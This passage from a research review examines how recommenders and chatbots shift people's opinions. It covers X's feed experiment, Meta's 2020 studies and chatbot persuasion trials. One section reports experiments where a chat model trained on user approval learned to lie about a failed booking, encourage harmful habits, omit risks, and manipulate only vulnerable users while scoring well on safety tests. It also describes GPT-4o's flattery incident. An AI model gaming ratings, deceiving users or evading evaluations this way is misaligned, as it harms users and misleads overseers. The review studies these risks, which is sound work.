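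*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. Under some conditions, the recommendations have no direct long-term effect on these people's opinions.

Some companies have been lengthening their recommenders' horizons. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that the industry still commonly trains recommenders to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, and describes a system that predicts which items will become part of a user's listening habits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that its method increased both engagement and retention in online A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Higher retention could mean that the recommender served people's existing preferences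 better or that it changed them.

Even a lasting change in someone's feed may not mean that their preferences changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that showing people unfamiliar content for a while can reveal an interest they already had, and the recommender then keeps serving that content. Field experiments on feeds have to separate what the recommender learns about a user from a change in the user.

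### Chat models trained on simulated approval

Chatbots can influence people in more ways than feeds can, because they write the content themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the thumbs-up experiment that Carroll described. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies. Training then made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

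The conversations covered four situations and began from about 128,000 different prompts. In one, users asked for a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk users out of the trip. When users wanted support for a harmful habit or a political view, it learned to encourage the habit or agree with the view, even an extreme one. In the last situation, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of these users went ahead. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

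Users would probably not all reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so the researchers repeated that part with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, which made its manipulation rare overall. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

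The problem was hard to fix. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the test scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some situations. In the booking case, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

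Most of these behaviours game a rating without changing what the person wants. The traveller wants the ticket throughout and gives a thumbs-up because of a false belief. (This still counts as influence in a DR-MDP, because θ includes beliefs.) The users with a harmful habit or an extreme view already have it when the conversation starts, and the model gets a thumbs-up by agreeing with them.

The undecided users come closest to the case Theorem 1 describes. The model's advice changes what they do, and their experience of doing it raises their later ratings. But the researchers programmed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful activity, an assumption they admit is unrealistic. And a user who goes ahead because nobody mentioned the risks may still have the same preferences as before.

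The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, which leaves little room for a strategy that loses approval now to gain more later. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The runs so far don't support the long-horizon prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it.

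### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, OpenAI used ratings from real users in a similar way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

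The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a test of the model trained without the ratings.

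The same bias affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and followed the response of users in a small A/B test, who seemed to like the new version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That makes the incident more like the clickbait example, in which a short horizon hides later damage, than like a long-term plan to change users.

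Much of the sycophancy in chat models seems to come from the text and example answers they learn to imitate, rather than from later training on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But these models learned from fixed sets of preference data, and a company that keeps training on its own users' ratings could see a larger effect.

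People's own choices also reward agreement less consistently than the GPT-4o story suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. Overall, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was much larger, at 23.4 points, when users of the public website Chatbot Arena voted on replies to mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. For the same kind of claim, annotators from five countries in another dataset preferred the less agreeable reply slightly more often, by 2.3 points. Whether approval rewards flattery seems to depend on who is judging and what they are judging.

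### What flattery does to real people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on real people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. They first gave 11 chat models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other forum members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Anthropic's 2026 analysis of its model Claude, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships, so the problem has outlasted GPT-4o.

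In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not measurably reduce its influence.

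Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to their source with similar questions. Training a model on these ratings would therefore favour the replies that left people less willing to make amends.

It isn't clear how much the sycophantic replies changed people compared with no AI. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The chatbot that criticised people may have produced part of the difference by making them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions right after one interaction, so the results don't show how long the effects last or what people did later.

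The change may also be in beliefs more than in preferences. Someone who thinks they did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, however much they value the friendship. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which could be enough to change whether people thought they were at fault.

The higher ratings also don't show that changing people is rewarded. People may enjoy agreement and rate it highly whether or not it affects them. An influence incentive of the kind in Theorem 1 requires the changed person to give higher ratings afterwards. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for several weeks and then asking both groups to rate the same new replies. If the sycophantic chatbot's group gave higher ratings, the flattery would have made them easier to please.

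## X's feed algorithm: a field experiment on political opinions

The sycophancy experiments measured people straight after one conversation. Field experiments on social media feeds last for weeks, and the participants use platforms they would be using anyway. Until recently, these experiments had found that feed algorithms had little or no effect on political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found an effect and offered an explanation for why earlier experiments had missed it.

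In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. Because anyone could switch, the researchers could run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to use one feed or the other.

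The polling company YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, during which the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later, which 4,965 completed. About 85% reported that they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. People who had to switch feeds were 1.8 percentage points more likely to drop out than people who didn't. The researchers calculated upper and lower limits for the effects that allow for selective drop-out, and concluded that drop-out doesn't explain their results.

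### Switching the algorithm on and off

Before the experiment, 1,206 of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Random assignment therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second. The table shows the averages at the end of the experiment.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
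|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved all four outcomes in a conservative direction, while switching it off did not significantly change any of them. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. On this index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations,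 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off experiment had three times as many participants, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so the researchers would very probably have detected a shift back of 0.12.

The effect seems to come from Republicans and Independents, since Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The combined estimates were within 0.005 standard deviations of zero. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from Hodler's university, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift, but the experiment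 did not cover longer periods.

### The accounts people kept following

Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, explains in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that they had expected some effect, but not one so clearly in one direction. To find out why, they looked at what the feeds contained and whom people followed.

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal ones 3% more common. The algorithmic feed also contained 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations.

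People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a user follows, including any they found through the algorithm, so switching the algorithm off again would not have restored their old feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. For people who had switched the algorithm on, it had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

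The researchers propose that the same thing had happened earlier to people who began the experiment on the algorithmic feed. These people had already found accounts they liked and kept following them after switching the algorithm off, so they still saw much of the content that had influenced them.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully test it, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off. The people who switched it off had been using it for an unknown length of time, and nobody had surveyed them before they started. Seven weeks without the algorithm didn't change their opinions, but the claim that the algorithm had changed them earlier is an inference.

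The table gives the inference some support. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like its long-term users, and only those who had stayed on the chronological feed differed much from the other groups. But people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who had picked the chronological one were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after the groups were reweighted to match on characteristics like these, but unmeasured differences could still explain it, such as a stronger wish for control among people who change a default setting.

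The evidence about followed accounts is also weaker than the evidence about opinions, because it comes only from the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, of whom just 556 had started on the chronological feed. And because the experiment didn't randomise whom people followed, the data can't show that the followed accounts make the opinions last, since people who have been persuaded may stay persuaded regardless of whom they follow.

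In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), four outside researchers call the study rigorous. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thinks the idea of persistence is probably its most important contribution, but calls it a hypothesis. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, warns against assuming that other platforms influence their users the same way.

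### The Meta experiments of 2020

The best-known null results come from the 2020 US presidential election, when outside academics ran experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

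*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the change increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced exposure to uncivil content by almost half. People also spent much less time on both platforms. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

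Two related experiments also found no change in attitudes. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced their knowledge of the news but did not change how polarised they were. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

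All three Meta experiments took something away from people who were already using the platform. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced them earlier, and the pages and groups they had joined sustained that influence, switching the algorithm off could easily have no effect. But the experiments would also have found no effect if the algorithm had never influenced anyone's politics, so their null results aren't evidence that its influence persists.

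Gauthier and colleagues find some further support in experiments that paid people to leave a platform, which also removes the accounts they follow. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although this result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. However, leaving a platform also removes much else and frees up time for other things.

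The X and Meta results also conflict less than they first seem to, since neither feed experiment found an effect on affective polarisation. The disagreement is mainly about opinions on current issues, and there are several possible reasons for it other than persistence:

- X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in the feeds of both Democrats and Republicans, and Facebook's may not have had a similar tilt.
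- The Meta experiments took place during a presidential campaign, when people's minds may be harder to change than in the summer of 2023.
- The participants' friends were still using algorithmic feeds, which could affect what they posted and shared.

Meta's involvement is another possible concern. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who was the project's independent observer, concluded that the company had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. But he also called the studies rigorous, and Meta could not censor the findings.

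An experiment that switched on Facebook's algorithm would do more to settle the question, but researchers would have to find users who had avoided the algorithm until then.

### YouTube and redesigned feeds

Making recommendations more one-sided doesn't always change opinions either. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the previous video and one from the other.

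The slanted recommender changed which videos people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives, for example, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than they did with the balanced recommender. The only significant effects on policy attitudes were two small conservative shifts in one of the minimum-wage studies, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, sequences of videos that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at the same level.

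These are good reasons to doubt that YouTube quickly radicalises people in large numbers. They are weaker evidence against slow effects like the one proposed for X, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average and the recommendations didn't depend on their viewing history. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on a small, susceptible group. They also describe a study with automated accounts in which YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist viewing history once the account switched to moderate videos. If effects persist because of the accounts people follow, they may be less persistent on platforms where those accounts matter less.

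Other researchers have changed long-term users' attitudes by redesigning their feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. Showing fewer of these posts near the top for ten days reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

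*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some moved conciliatory posts up the feed, and others added reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced the gap by about 1.5 degrees, while in recent decades it has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

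So long-term users can still change, at least slightly. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation that opinions persist because the accounts people follow keep supplying similar posts. It fits less well with the idea that early exposure fixes views permanently.

### Opinions, preferences and engagement

Policy opinions differ from deep preferences. Someone who comes to see the investigations into Trump as an attempt to stop his campaign has acquired a new belief. Giving inflation a higher priority looks more like a change in preferences, but it could also follow from a belief that prices are rising faster. Party identification is probably closer to a lasting commitment, and it didn't change. Laspra interprets this as showing that the algorithm can affect which issues people prioritise and how they interpret events without altering their underlying political identity.

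The experiment also does not show that X's algorithm was optimising for the shift. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, sees the shift as a by-product of ranking posts by engagement when the most engaging political posts on X happened to be conservative. Engagement-based ranking can change the political mix of a feed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a study on Bluesky in which this kind of ranking amplified toxic and morally charged political posts around the 2024 election.

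In Carroll and colleagues' model, a change in opinions counts as influence even if it is a by-product. But Theorem 1 would apply only if people engaged more because their opinions had changed. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched the algorithm on, but a feed full of popular posts would probably have that effect whether or not anyone's opinions changed.

### Measuring people who have already been influenced

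If the persistence explanation is right, a survey taken today partly measures the effects of past algorithms. Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, and 76% of the X experiment's participants were already using it when the experiment began.

If both groups in an experiment have used an algorithm for years, comparing them after one group stops shows only the effect of stopping. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from stopping but a clear effect from starting, so researchers who had only tested switching the algorithm off might have concluded that it was harmless.

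Switching someone from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one doesn't show how their opinions would have developed without the algorithm, because their chronological feed still includes the accounts the algorithm led them to follow.

Developers who learn a single user's preferences have the same difficulty. For a new assistant, the initial reward objective uses the preferences the user has on the day they first open it. By then, the user may have spent years on algorithmic feeds, so an assistant that protects those preferences will also protect any changes the feeds made to them.

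Pooling the answers of millions of people doesn't solve this. Each person's answer can be treated as a sum:

measured opinion = natural opinion + shift caused by past exposure + noise

Averaging over more people reduces the noise but not the average shift. Suppose, for illustration, that past exposure had moved each of the 76% on the algorithmic feed by 0.12 standard deviations and had not affected the others. The pooled average would then be off by about 0.09 standard deviations. That would be hard to notice in a sample of 100 people, where the standard error is about 0.1. In a sample of a million, the standard error falls to 0.001, but the shift is still 0.09. A shift this small may matter less for a single user than day-to-day changes in their opinions, but it can be the main source of error in a large sample.

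Liu and colleagues note that developers train recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations helped to shape, and that what people watch changes their later tastes.

Newspapers, television and friends influenced people's opinions long before feeds did, which is a fair reason not to treat the opinions people held before using an algorithm as their true ones. Measuring the algorithm's effect still requires estimating what the same people would have thought without it.

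People who have never used X are an imperfect source for that estimate because they differ from users in other ways and the platform may have influenced them indirectly. Laspra notes that only about 21% of US adults report using X, but that journalists and politicians bring what happens there into newspapers and parliamentary debates.

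## Chatbots and writing assistants: experiments on changing opinions

In experiments with chatbots and writing assistants, researchers can control both what the text argues for and how much users know about its purpose. In the most open experiments, volunteers talk to a chatbot whose task is to change their minds. In the least open, people use an ordinary assistant for weeks, and its responses include an argument only when the subject comes up. An experiment that compared the two approaches found that open persuasion changed opinions roughly ten times as much.

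### Chatbots told to persuade

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Their manuscript reports 76,977 participants, while Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) reports more than 42,000. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model for two to ten turns. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

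A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed with it by 26.1 points.

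In one part of the study, the researchers optimised chatbots directly for influence. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial ones. The gain could probably be larger, because all the drafts came from the same instructions and varied little.

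Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

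The chatbots had more influence on people who opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points before their 2025 elections. About one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people had firm party loyalties. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points (Petrova, *AI can change political opinions*, 2025).

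Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 people. In August 2025, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition, and others watched a campaign video, up to a minute long, that made the same case. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5.

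In November, four models argued against each participant's view on either tuition or a higher minimum wage. The effects ranged from 12 percentage points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with the 0–100 ratings in the other experiments, because someone who moves from indifference to mild support counts as a full convert. The comparison with the video also favours the chatbots, because the typical conversation lasted seven turns. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the effects lasted.

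### What the arguments change

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by changing beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions for the models. The most effective, to use facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values were less effective than the plain one. Petrova reports that the chatbots in the candidate experiments lost more than half of their effect when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

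The beliefs that people acquire this way may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that in the most persuasive set-ups, a chatbot made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People who change their minds because of a false claim still have grounds for complaint, even if what they want hasn't changed.

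Chen and colleagues found less support for the idea that facts are what persuade people. Across the models they tested, the same fact-based instructions were no more persuasive than plain ones, and they reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. When another model rated the conversations, larger changes of opinion were associated with calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, but not with heavier use of sources and numbers. This doesn't show that calls to action work, because a chatbot may suggest a petition when the person is already changing their mind.

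Even when facts persuade people, their preferences may change too. Someone who hears a lot about a policy's cost may also come to care more about cost.

### Real choices and moral judgements

Some researchers have measured whether people give away money, which is better evidence of what they want than a rating on a scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders and included real donations to charity as an outcome. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the AI systems raised more in donations. They also moved people's policy views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. Donations still depend on people's beliefs, such as how much good they think the charity does with the money.

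*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants browsed a real catalogue of e-books, picked one to receive, and could then keep it or take $1 instead. When a chatbot was free to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, substantially more than when the sponsored books merely appeared among the options. More people also chose sponsored books with promotion than with placement alone when the researchers warned them about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books. People who had received a sales pitch were not significantly less willing to keep their book.

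The chatbot changed which books people chose, and they seemed to value their choices about as much. But few people have a settled preference between books they haven't read, so the chatbot may have created a preference where there was none, or only changed people's beliefs about which book they would enjoy. The dollar test is also coarse, because someone who values a book at $2 and someone who values it at $10 will both keep it.

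*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had less influence when people were told it was trying to persuade them. In the earlier sycophancy experiments, by contrast, telling people only that a reply came from an AI made no measurable difference.

Yue Teng and colleagues ran an experiment on moral judgements without telling participants its purpose. According to Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026), 53 people first rated several moral scenarios. They then discussed four of these with a chatbot that argued for a position, and another four with a neutral one. Their ratings of the first four moved towards the chatbot's position by between 0.74 and 1.58 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had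 grown to between 1.04 and 2.07. Ratings did not change after the neutral conversations, and participants said they hadn't noticed any attempt to persuade them.

In some ways this comes closer to measuring preferences than the political experiments do. A scenario supplies most of the relevant facts, so a changed judgement is less likely to be due to new information. The neutral conversations also provide a baseline for natural drift and for the effect of answering the same questions repeatedly.

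But the researchers describe the danger as manipulation of "foundational moral values", and ratings of a few scenarios can't show that those values changed. The chatbot may have pointed out a consequence that people had overlooked. If so, they applied the same values with a better understanding of the scenario. Stronger evidence would be a matching shift in scenarios that nobody had discussed, or in choices that required people to give something up.

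The size of the effect also calls for caution, because studies that compare people with themselves sometimes divide the average change by how much the changes vary between people. This can give a much larger number than dividing by how much opinions vary, so the figures can't be compared directly with those from the large political experiments. An effect that grows for two weeks without further contact would also be unusual, since well over half of the effect in the larger experiments disappeared within a month. The study had 53 participants, and its result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

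### Influence as a side effect

People can also change their minds while using AI for another task. In experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026, people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that offered biased suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the position promoted in the suggestions, and warning them about the bias did not reduce this shift.

A writing assistant may change opinions differently from a chatbot's argument, because writers help make the case for the other side. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people value an option more once they have chosen it, and accepting a suggested sentence could have a similar effect on opinions. If so, a warning to distrust the assistant may come too late or address the wrong source of influence, because by then people are agreeing with something they wrote.

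The experimenters had deliberately biased these suggestions. A 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* compared Wikipedia's accounts of historical events with AI summaries written without any request for a slant. The AI summaries still led readers to somewhat different opinions. Wikipedia isn't necessarily neutral, and the comparison can't show what readers would have thought if they had read neither. But it is relevant in practice, because many people now ask a chatbot about things they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia.

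Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention. Writing assistants and summaries already have that attention, whereas a campaign's chatbot has to win it. Assistants and summaries could therefore influence far more people than open persuasion does, even if they affect each person less.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The strongest evidence that everyday influence is small comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of those groups then each had one openly persuasive conversation.

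Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. These experiments measure the effect on people whom researchers pay to have such a conversation. The effect on a population also depends on how many people would have one without being paid. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to its chatbots. If the conversation moved each of those people by 0.36 standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift among the targeted voters would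 be about 0.006 standard deviations.

The cost of reaching people also shrinks AI's advantage over older methods. Chen and colleagues, cited by Simon, estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter once that cost is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI persuasion is hardly visible outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is some evidence against a very large effect. But many things affect elections, and the effect of advertisements is a poor guide to how persuasive chatbot conversations can be.

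The two results in the field experiment differ by a factor of about ten, which could have more than one explanation. Perhaps one person in ten discussed the policy enough to be affected as much as they would be by an open conversation, and the rest never raised it. Or perhaps most people encountered the argument occasionally, and it barely changed their opinions. A more popular topic could produce a much larger average effect in the first case but might make little difference in the second.

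Timing may explain part of the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. If that effect faded as fast as those in the British and American experiments, between 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still about four times the effect of stealth persuasion.

The small effect is also hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and the standard error of a simple difference between two of them would be about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that error, but probably not enough to rule out either zero or an effect twice as large. The experiment would have clearly detected an effect near 0.36.

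The experiment leaves three important possibilities open:

- **Other topics.** It covered one economic policy. People may ask an assistant about their health, work or relationships far more often, which would give it more chances to influence them.
- **Longer use.** If the effect kept building at the same rate and never faded, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations in a year. If each week's contribution faded by 60% a month, it would level off at about 0.04.
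- **Training on feedback.** The chatbot had a fixed task, arguing against whatever the user thought. A system trained on users' approval has more reason to agree with them, as in the sycophancy experiments, and it could learn which users to influence and when.

The last of these matters most for theories of influence incentives. The experiment tested how well a chatbot could carry out a strategy someone else had chosen, and did not reward the chatbot for finding a better one.

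### One user and the average over many

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny for a single user. It would move someone from the median opinion to about the 51st percentile, while a shift of 0.36 would move them to the 64th. When an assistant learns one person's preferences, ordinary wavering like that in the kidney experiments would probably cause larger errors than a shift of 0.034.

When a developer averages over many users, the direction of the shifts matters as much as their size. Write c for the part of the shift that all users share and uᵢ for the part peculiar to user i. Across n users, the average shift is

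c + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

If the individual parts are independent and have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the typical size of the second term is σ/√n. This term shrinks as the number of users, n, grows, but c stays the same.

Suppose that a chatbot shifts each user's opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, with a separate coin toss deciding the direction for each user. A second chatbot shifts every user's opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, but always in the same direction. With more than about 112 users, the second chatbot has the larger typical effect on the average opinion.

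Shifts don't have to be identical to survive averaging. If any two users' shifts have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The typical size of the average shift never falls below σ√ρ, however many users there are. The table gives this size in standard deviations, using a correlation of only 0.01.

| Number of users | Independent shifts of 0.36 | Shifts of 0.36 with a correlation of 0.01 | Common shift of 0.034 |
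|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

Even with this slight correlation, the average shift across a million users is about 0.036, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the shifts were independent. Shifts could be correlated because many people use the same model, or because an update changes how it answers everyone.

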